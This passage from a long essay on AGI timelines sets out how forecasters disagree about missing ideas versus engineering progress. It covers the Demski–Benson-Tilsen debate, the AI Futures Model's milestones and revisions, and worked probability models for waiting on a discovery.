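| Reliability over long tasks | Yes | Yes, where a program can check the result | Yes | Mostly | Good for checkable tasks, thin for real work | Towards a missing idea: horizons on real work inside companies stay under an hour while METR's keep doubling |
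| Acting in the physical world | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Thin | Towards engineering: success in unfamiliar buildings rises steadily with hours of practice |
| Practice for work that is hard to grade | Partly | Not so far | Partly | Partly | Thin | Towards engineering: METR's staff start using evaluations that models designed |
| Data needed to learn something new | Partly | Partly, for text | Yes | No | Thin for single new skills | Towards engineering: each tenfold rise in computing power keeps cutting the examples a new skill needs |
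| Learning after deployment | Yes with context and notes, partly with weights | Not for weights | Partly | Not for weights | Thin | Towards engineering: after a thousand small corrections, a model handles cases nobody explained and keeps its old skills |
| New concepts and questions | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Very thin | Towards engineering: mathematicians find a new concept in Claude's proof and use it elsewhere |

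## How forecasters with short and long timelines argue the point

Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones mostly accept the same list of obstacles. They disagree about how many ideas it would take to overcome them and whether AI can help find those ideas.

Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debate this at length in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Both are AI safety researchers who would like AGI research to stop. Their forecasts are for superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost anything better than people, which is a higher bar than AGI. Demski came to the debate giving it a 50 to 60 per cent chance of arriving by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave the leading laboratories' current line of work less than a 4 per cent chance of producing it by then.

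### Benson-Tilsen's case for a long wait

Benson-Tilsen's argument has five steps:

1. A general mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain such ideas by accident, any more than a pile of steel happens to be a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. Nobody therefore knows how much is left to find.
5. Someone that uncertain should spread the forecast over a long period, which leaves little chance of success in the next five years.

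Language models look like good evidence against the third step. Benson-Tilsen replies that a computer may hold a fluent conversation either because it is more intelligent than anyone expected or because conversation takes less intelligence than people thought. He thinks most people accepted the first explanation and forgot the second.

He thinks the missing part is the ability to form ideas independently. A child works out largely alone what a chair is and attaches the word to the idea later, whereas a language model gets the idea from text whose writers already had it. Text is also a poor record of thinking, because writers leave out most of their false starts. And developers train models mainly on short tasks with clear results, while evolution selected brains by how well they served an animal over its whole life.

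If he is right, past progress is a poor guide to the future. He compares human writing to a dam upstream. The water rose quickly as the dam opened, but the dam is now fully open. Other dams may open later, but nobody knows how many it would take.

### Demski's replies

Demski started with a simple extrapolation. He estimated that models wrote like primary-school children in 2018 and like graduate students in 2024, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped improving near human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that this would be no coincidence for a system that learns from human writing. Demski agreed that the argument failed as he had stated it.

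Demski's better argument is that laboratories have changed method before. A model trained only to imitate text can at best match the quality of writing that people produce in large quantities. Preference training, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are trained on tasks that can be scored exactly, so their limit is whatever can be tested, which may be far above human performance. Demski expects the laboratories to change method again when this one stops producing gains.

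An audience member at an earlier live debate objected that each solved shortcoming would only reveal another. Demski replied that this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first unsolved problem with a superintelligence could kill everyone, but that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again.

His third reply is that AI only has to be good enough at research to take over finding and fixing its own shortcomings; it doesn't have to match people at everything. Even a model with no originality might find every published idea about AI and turn it into working code. He gives the example of a professor whose design for a thinking machine would take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If a model could build it in a few weeks, people could test many ideas that nobody has had time to try.

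### The unproved steps

The argument from changes of method relies on two examples. Both are successes, and both used ideas that were already several years old. They show that laboratories are good at adopting a known idea when they need one, but Demski's argument requires more than that if the next idea doesn't exist yet.

Even a reliable rate of change would not give a date. Demski puts the rate at about one change every two years. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the five and a half years from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 should bring 2.75 of them on average. The chance of getting at least a given number is then:

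| Changes of method needed | Chance of getting them by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | under 0.1% |

Demski and Benson-Tilsen could both accept this rate and still disagree completely about 2030, because neither can count the ideas still missing. Benson-Tilsen would add that the ones he has in mind are much harder to find than preference training was.

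Unlimited retries make eventual success more likely, but they are little help in predicting when it will come. Lenat could retry as often as he liked for more than thirty years, and Cyc still didn't learn by itself. Retrying also helps only if researchers can tell that the last attempt failed, which is hard for abilities that take months to become apparent.

The argument that AI will take over research risks being circular, because if research needs the missing ability, AI can't take over research until someone has supplied it. Demski partly concedes this, saying his case may depend on current models being at least slightly creative. His main evidence is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which a model that was shown only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski sees this as learning a new concept,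 but Benson-Tilsen thinks the model only attached a name to something it had already learned.

The evidence is now better, but mixed. Two models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method achieved little, which supports Benson-Tilsen. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports Demski's more modest claim that AI can speed up research without being very original. METR's figure doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, who doubted that AI would more than double the speed of research towards AGI but explicitly excluded whatever the laboratories were already doing.

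Benson-Tilsen's argument is weak at its last step, because uncertainty alone doesn't make an early date unlikely. Suppose someone knows only that the wait will be between one year and a hundred. If every year is equally likely, the chance of success within five years is about 4 per cent. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that one to two years is as likely as fifty to a hundred, the chance is 35 per cent. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen puts his own probability at about 0.5 to 1 per cent. To justify an estimate that low, he needs a positive reason to believe that many ideas are missing or that each is very hard to find.

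He reasons that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind, and even a genius has only a few, so extra time and staff help very little. Demski asks why AI should be like that when an ordinary programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by working at it. The historical evidence partly supports both of them. Two large changes account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach's team reconstructed, but neither required a once-in-a-century genius.

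By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 to about 30 per cent, mostly by working through his own premises. He assumed one change every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants made a major difference to research. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to succeed before funding ran short around 2028. He gave larger training runs alone no more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by mid-2030, even if they grew more than 500-fold.

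### Which of their examples have dated

Demski described two failures he had seen himself. Models explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden logical error, often because they assumed what they were meant to prove. He suspected that training to satisfy users caused much of this, and that better training could fix it. Both examples now look very old, since in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which let a computer check every step for such logical errors.

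One commenter thought the debaters had missed a bigger weakness in models, their inability to act sensibly over long periods. At the time, models ran a simulated shop badly and couldn't finish a Pokémon game without special help. The commenter promised to give short timelines at least a 75 per cent chance if models became competent at this kind of work, and accepted realistic programming tasks of 8 to 16 hours as the test. METR's estimates passed that length in 2026, and models now finish unfamiliar games more efficiently than people do. There is still some doubt about whether models can do realistic tasks of that length, since OpenAI's agents were 80 per cent reliable only on internal research tasks of about 12 minutes.

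Benson-Tilsen also made predictions. He thought that for the next few years language models probably would not:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data (he later said he should have written 1,000 or 3,000)

The third prediction seems safe so far. Demski's best evidence against it was the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in which models learned from about as much language as a person does and reached the level of GPT-2, which was six years old by then. The second has held up reasonably well, because people still choose most of the questions. The first is the most likely to be proved wrong, since mathematicians might yet find a new concept in Claude's proof.

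With these predictions, he could accept almost everything AI achieved in 2026 without changing his date. In the comments he said he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars soon worked or AI took over some simple management jobs. This consistency is a strength, but it also means that his view gives little warning, because AI could come very close to automating research before any of his predictions failed.

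Demski described a world two years ahead, in mid-2027, in which programming and mathematics with AI mostly just work. Much of this happened sooner than he forecast. He also gave people in that world a 30 per cent chance of creating superintelligence within a few more years, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

### Expecting both a missing idea and an early date

Demis Hassabis agrees with Benson-Tilsen that something important is missing, but his timeline is close to the optimists'. In a January 2026 discussion published by the World Economic Forum, he said there might be "one or two missing ingredients", including the ability to come up with a new question or theory. He still gave a 50 per cent chance that AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, would arrive by the end of the decade.

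Hassabis then shortened his forecast. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May he was growing more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

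Demis Hassabis didn't say that anyone had found the missing ingredients. In October he still thought AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* mentions his "Einstein test" for AGI, in which a system with only the knowledge of Einstein's day would have to come up with relativity.

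Hassabis's forecast therefore assumes that a laboratory like his will find one or two ideas within about three years. This is the same argument Demski makes from changes of method, and it has the same unproved step. The post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* calls it remarkable that he lists such large gaps and then forecasts three to five years. The two statements are consistent only if he expects the ideas to be fairly easy to find, and he has published little evidence that they are.

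Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is less sure about the date. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research. He thought more data and computing would still bring improvements, but not leaps like those of the previous decade. He saw the models' main fault as generalising much worse than people do.

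Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every trick. He expected another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years, a wide range, as one would expect from someone who thinks an idea is missing and doesn't know who will find it.

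His company is looking for new ideas, but it is still expensive to run. It has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it will use Nvidia's newest computers. In August investors hinted that its first model was close, and there was an unconfirmed rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which would be the idea Daniel is waiting for. No release seems to have followed.

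Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

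In 2022 he gave the example that no language model, however large, would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions within a year or so. Text probably contains more physics than he thought, but that doesn't settle whether it contains enough to run a robot. He never expected a very long wait. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

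François Chollet said in mid-2024 that language models were a detour on the way to AGI and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. By August 2025 he had shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five, because models had started to adapt to new problems. He still wanted to combine neural networks with program search, as ARC contestants do.

### Agreeing on the method but not on the date

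Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees much less need for a new idea. In the same discussion as Hassabis, he argued that models good at programming and AI research will speed up work on the next generation, which will speed up the one after. AI can't easily shorten the time it takes to make chips and train models. He thought this could take a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

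The argument assumes that models can learn everything essential to research in this way. In reply, Hassabis questioned that assumption. He said it was easier to see how AI would automate programming and mathematics because people can verify the results, whereas testing a prediction in physics or chemistry may require a slow experiment.

Amodei's predictions can already be checked against events. In 2025 he predicted a model at the level of a Nobel prizewinner in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and in January 2026 he still thought this would prove roughly right. He also said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most, or perhaps all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so "most" was a fair guess if he meant writing code. "All" looks wrong, since OpenAI's agents were still failing three-quarters of the company's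 complex inference tasks in November.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a long wait for transformative AI, but his argument doesn't depend on a missing idea. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he discusses timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as the need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly".

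Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could achieve so much with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of runaway progress from software alone in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how well labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure as σ.

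Kokotajlo's argument allows for missing ideas, because he expects automated researchers to find them. It therefore depends on those researchers being much better at inventing methods than the models Epoch AI tested. Erdil's argument would hold even if they were that good, since he thinks finding ideas accounts for only part of the delay.

### What the dates refer to

Forecasters' dates differ partly because their definitions do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement in September that GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", which would mean the wait is over or nearly over. Everyone in the table below is forecasting something harder to reach.

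| Forecaster | What they think is missing | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Several deep ideas | About 1 per cent or less by 2030 | Superintelligence |
| Demski, 2025 | One or two changes of method | About 30 per cent by 2030 | Superintelligence |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A way to generalise as people do | 5 to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person |
| LeCun, October 2024 | A different foundation, learned from the senses | Several years, perhaps a decade | Human-level AI |
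| Chollet, August 2025 | Efficient learning of new skills | About 5 years | AGI |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Consistent and original thinking | 2 to 3 years | AGI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Little beyond faster research and more computing | A few years at most | Nobel level in many fields |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Little that automated research won't find | Over 50 per cent before 2029 | AI better than any human expert |
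| Erdil, November 2026 | Mostly computing and data | Median 2040 | Full automation |

Hassabis and Benson-Tilsen both think AI lacks originality, but they give very different dates. Erdil worries less about missing ideas than Hassabis does, yet expects to wait more than ten years longer for his own milestone. A forecaster's view of what is missing is therefore a poor guide to their date unless they also say how long it will take to supply. Daniel, for example, could be right about the invoices and still expect AGI before 2030.

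Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet also have a stake in the debate, since each leads an organisation built on his own view of what AI needs. That is a reason to give their arguments more weight than their confidence, though people who commit their careers to a view often hold it sincerely.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

People who doubt the current paradigm often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel on the future of AI research published the results in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

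That is good evidence that many researchers saw something missing. Random error for a sample this size is only about four percentage points. But the respondents chose to take part, and most were academics, so the result may not represent the views of the people who build the largest models. The respondents also answered when reasoning models were at most a few months old.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "scaling up current AI approaches" might mean training a larger model in the same way, or it might include new kinds of reinforcement learning, better harnesses and everything else laboratories were working on. Demski doubted that larger training runs alone would be enough, so he might well have ticked "unlikely" while giving superintelligence by 2030 a 30 per cent chance. Hassabis might have answered the same way and predicted AGI within five years.

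The question didn't cover when AGI would arrive, how many ideas it would take or how long each might take to find. Anyone who cites the 76 per cent as evidence for a late date has to supply those estimates. A better survey would have respondents estimate the probability of AGI by a stated year twice, first assuming that nobody finds a major new method and then without that assumption.

### What each side has revised since 2024

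Sceptics have had to give up many of their examples. They once cited arithmetic, grid puzzles, unfamiliar games and long proofs as signs of a deep gap, but models could handle most of these within a year or two. Some sceptics now forecast earlier dates as well. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil used to expect AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, partly because models that could solve olympiad mathematics still failed at simple planning. His median date for full automation is 2040, about thirteen years away. The milestones differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but his forecast has clearly moved earlier.

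The optimists have changed their explanation more than their dates. Before reasoning models, many of them expected most progress to come from larger training runs. Now they expect it to come from reinforcement learning, tools, better harnesses and AI that helps with research. The sceptics were partly right, because scaling the methods of 2023 would not have been enough. But the laboratories found the additional methods quickly, which supports Demski's view.

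The optimists still haven't shown that success on tasks a program can check leads to good judgement about what to work on. Most sceptics haven't said how many more of their own predictions would have to fail before they changed their minds, though a few have, including the commenter on the debate. Predictions for a single year are easier to score. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

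## How to put both kinds of gap into a forecast

Ruth would forecast by extending a trend, because she thinks each year's spending buys another stretch of progress. Daniel would base his forecast on how long discoveries usually take. Forecasters have built both kinds of model, and anyone unsure whether Ruth or Daniel is right needs to combine them.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, uses a model in which ideas arrive as a smooth flow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its main inputs as coding labour (from people and AI together), experiment compute and research taste. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. The model then multiplies by taste:

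research effort = research taste × experiments run.

Research effort improves the software, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Better software and larger training runs produce better AI, which brings more coding labour and better research taste to the next round.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and would therefore count as AGI.

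The group first forecast the Automated Coder's arrival by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon that milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1.

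In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, which is an excess of 1 over the baseline of 1. He thought the excess was doubling every 5 months and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, or an excess of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting figure affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting at 1.2 makes the forecast date a year later. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of 10 months would delay it to early 2030.

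This calculation has no term for a missing idea. It assumes that the excess keeps doubling until it reaches 19, and the full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If some of those tasks need the kind of learning Daniel describes, uplift could rise on schedule to 8 or 10 and then stay there.

### The authors' dates and adjustments

The authors adjust the model's output to allow for unknown obstacles. They have revised their dates three times since January 2026, but press reports still quote the January dates. The table gives their median dates for the Automated Coder up to August.

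| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one.

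Lifland moved his August dates later than the model's to allow for its unknown flaws and for a possible shortage of data. Halstead thought the model too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70 to 60 per cent by January 2030, and from nearly 90 to 80 per cent by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, he also made the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case research has stages that can't overlap.

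Kokotajlo barely adjusted the model's dates. He had written in December 2025 that AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another, but that two, learning after deployment and data efficiency, still seemed plausible to him. He would not have been very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they combine several worries. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2070 must include some allowance for a missing idea, but readers can't tell how much. If a lab solved continual learning tomorrow, readers wouldn't know how far to move his date.

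The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They revised their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

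They then kept only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by that much, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. Keeping only runs that were very unlikely under the model also means relying on its most extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues tried to find where the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

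Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research, so its findings can't show how quickly an AI researcher would become good at everything else. He also suspects that much of the speed-up comes from extra experiment compute. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI.

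He also doubts the staff's estimates. With λ at 0.5, making every researcher seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should be willing to fire 98 per cent of its researchers to keep its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3, not counting any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

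Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, because the November dates depend heavily on one company's recent progress and outsiders can't see most of the data behind METR's estimate.

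### Forecasts based on the human brain

The targets in older models of this kind came from biology. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and worked out when developers would have enough computing power. Her median was 2050. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's processing speed to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

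Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's approach to include AI doing some of the research, and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and with newer figures his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Like the AI Futures Model, these forecasts assume that someone will have found a suitable method by the time there is enough computing power to use it.

### Waiting for a discovery

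Waiting-time models drop that assumption. If an idea has a constant hazard rate *h* and could arrive at any moment, the chance of finding it within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*ht*).

If the rate *h* is 10 per cent a year, the chance is 39 per cent within five years and 63 per cent within ten. Choosing *h* is the hard part, because the event has never happened.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a way to do this for AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. That person could treat each year as a trial that failed. If the first trial had a chance *p* of success and *n* trials have failed, the chance for the next one is

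*v* ÷ (*v*/*p* + *n*),

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the person holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which *p* is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

Laplace's eighteenth-century rule is the special case in which *p* is one half and *v* is 1. Applied to AI in 1956, it would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Davidson thought this absurd. He looked at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken, and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 lower the yearly chance to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4 per cent chance of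 AGI by 2036.

He got higher estimates when he counted trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years, because both were rising fast and so the same period contained more trials. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

That looks far too low now, but the method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. It also can't justify great pessimism. Davidson found that to get a figure below about 5 per cent, you would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut first trial, and the complaint has some force.

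The method suits a single missing idea better, because there may be a date when researchers first recognised the problem. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, has been known since 1989. If the chance of solving it in the first year was 1 in 10 and *v* is 1, then after 37 years of failure the chance for the next year is 1 in 47, or about 2 per cent. But far more people work on it now. If next year's work will equal a quarter of everything done since 1989, there have been only about four failed trials of that size. The same starting odds then give 1 in 14, or 7 per cent, and the starting odds should be higher because each trial includes much more work than a single year did in 1989.

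The historical cases gave yearly rates of 3 to 4 per cent with loose dates and 37 per cent with strict ones, so 10 per cent is defensible, but only as a guess.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the known work between current AI and transformative AI would take 8 years with today's resources. If λ is 0.5, four times the resources would double the speed and cut the time to 4 years. There is also a probability *q* that an idea is missing, in which case the known work can't start until someone finds it. The hazard rate for finding the idea is 10 per cent a year with today's resources, and its elasticity with respect to resources is 0.25, so four times the resources raise it by a factor of 4^0.25, or 1.41, to about 14 per cent a year.

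If *D* is the length of the known work, the chance of finishing within *T* years is zero when *T* is less than *D*. Otherwise it is

*P* = (1 − *q*) + *q* × (1 − e^(−*h*(*T* − *D*))).

The first term covers the case where no idea is missing and the work finishes on time. The second covers the case where an idea is missing and someone finds it early enough to leave *D* years for the remaining work.

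Take a five-year forecast with fourfold resources and *q* at 0.5:

1. The known work needs 4 of the 5 years, which leaves 1 year to find the idea.
2. The chance of finding it in that year is 1 − e^(−0.141), or about 13 per cent.
3. The chance of finishing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13, or about 57 per cent.

The ten-year forecast leaves 2 years for the search with today's resources and 6 with four times as much.

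| Probability that an idea is missing | Within 5 years, today's resources | Within 5 years, fourfold resources | Within 10 years, today's resources | Within 10 years, fourfold resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 83% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 57% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 31% | 35% | 66% |

With fourfold resources, two people who agree on everything except *q* can make five-year forecasts that differ by more than 50 percentage points. Their ten-year forecasts differ by only 25 points, because a search usually succeeds within six years.

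At a *q* of 0.5, the extra money raises the ten-year chance by about 20 points. If it only sped up the known work and left the hazard rate at 10 per cent, the chance would still be 73 per cent. So about two-thirds of the benefit comes from shortening the work that follows the idea, which leaves more of the ten years for finding it. Money can shorten the expected wait considerably even when it does little to help researchers find the idea.

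A real forecast should use a spread of possible lengths for the known work instead of exactly 4 or 8 years. A forecaster could take that spread from the AI Futures Model, as long as they use its output before the authors adjust it for unknown obstacles.

### What to do when a year passes

Ruth and Daniel both expect no transformative AI in the first year, so its absence then tells them nothing about who is right. It starts to count only when one of them would have expected success. Suppose the known work had a 70 per cent chance of being finished by year five if no idea was missing, and only a 10 per cent chance otherwise. If year five ends without success, *q* rises from 0.5 to

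(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Forecasters needn't wait that long if they choose a measure on which the two explanations differ. Suppose errors on the unexplained invoices have an 80 per cent chance of falling this year if nothing is missing, and a 30 per cent chance if an idea is. If the errors fall, *q* drops from 0.5 to 0.27, and if they don't, it rises to 0.78. The average of the two new values, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 0.5, so anyone who would shorten a forecast on good news has to be ready to lengthen it on bad news. Tadepalli thinks many people failed to do this in November, when they reacted strongly to METR's findings and took little notice of Google DeepMind catching up with its rivals without any sign of a comparable speed-up.

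The hazard rate also needs updating, but by less. In Davidson's formula with *v* at 1, a year without the idea lowers a rate of 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. With *v* at 10, the rate falls only to 9.9 per cent. Rising research effort could easily cancel out either change.

Short delays are especially weak evidence. Greenblatt revised his forecast in August 2025 partly because models had not reached a time horizon of eight hours, which he had thought fairly plausible by then. About six months later, according to Cotra, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The delay was a few months, and the error in the measurement could be equivalent to many more months of progress.

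Another way to update a forecast is to write a detailed scenario and compare its pace with that of actual events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this with AI 2027, a scenario their group published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75. The method works well for known work, but it might not reveal a missing idea until progress had stalled, because every measure could rise on schedule until then. The result also depends on the measure chosen. Naam calculates that the task lengths the scenario gave for AI working at 80 per cent success were more than a hundred times those OpenAI and Google now find in their own research.

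The AI Futures Project notes that if progress disappoints, a forecast can widen rather than narrow as evidence comes in. This is partly because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the remaining probability spreads over more years.

### What to do when a barrier falls

When AI overcomes a supposed conceptual barrier, the right update depends on whether doing so took a new idea. If more of a known method was enough, the barrier was never a missing idea, and anyone who said it was should lower their *q* for similar barriers, because they call barriers conceptual too readily. If it did take a new idea, the hazard rate for similar ideas should rise. The same formula applies, with 1 added to the *v* in the numerator for each success. Finding one idea in two years of looking raises a rate of 10 per cent to (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 17 per cent.

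The count has to include barriers that AI has not yet overcome. If a forecaster listed five in 2024 and AI has since overcome two, the rate should be based on all five, even though only those two made the news. Barriers named later belong on a new list with its own start date. Otherwise the list never gets shorter, and successes can't change the forecast.

Recent experience suggests that people have updated too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitics, were among the furthest behind, and AI experts and Todd also expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. A good forecaster is wrong in both directions about equally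 often, so a run of surprises in one direction is a reason to make larger updates. But a long wait for a missing idea could still follow 18 months of fast progress on known engineering work.

Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to allow for the unknown. For an earlier forecast, his model's date was the end of 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown obstacles. In late 2025 he was glad he had, and he moved his next forecast later for the same reason. If his November forecast is right, both adjustments went the wrong way. It is still reasonable to allow for unknown obstacles, but forecasters should also allow for unknown help, such as a sudden jump in how much AI adds to research.

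### Common errors in combining them

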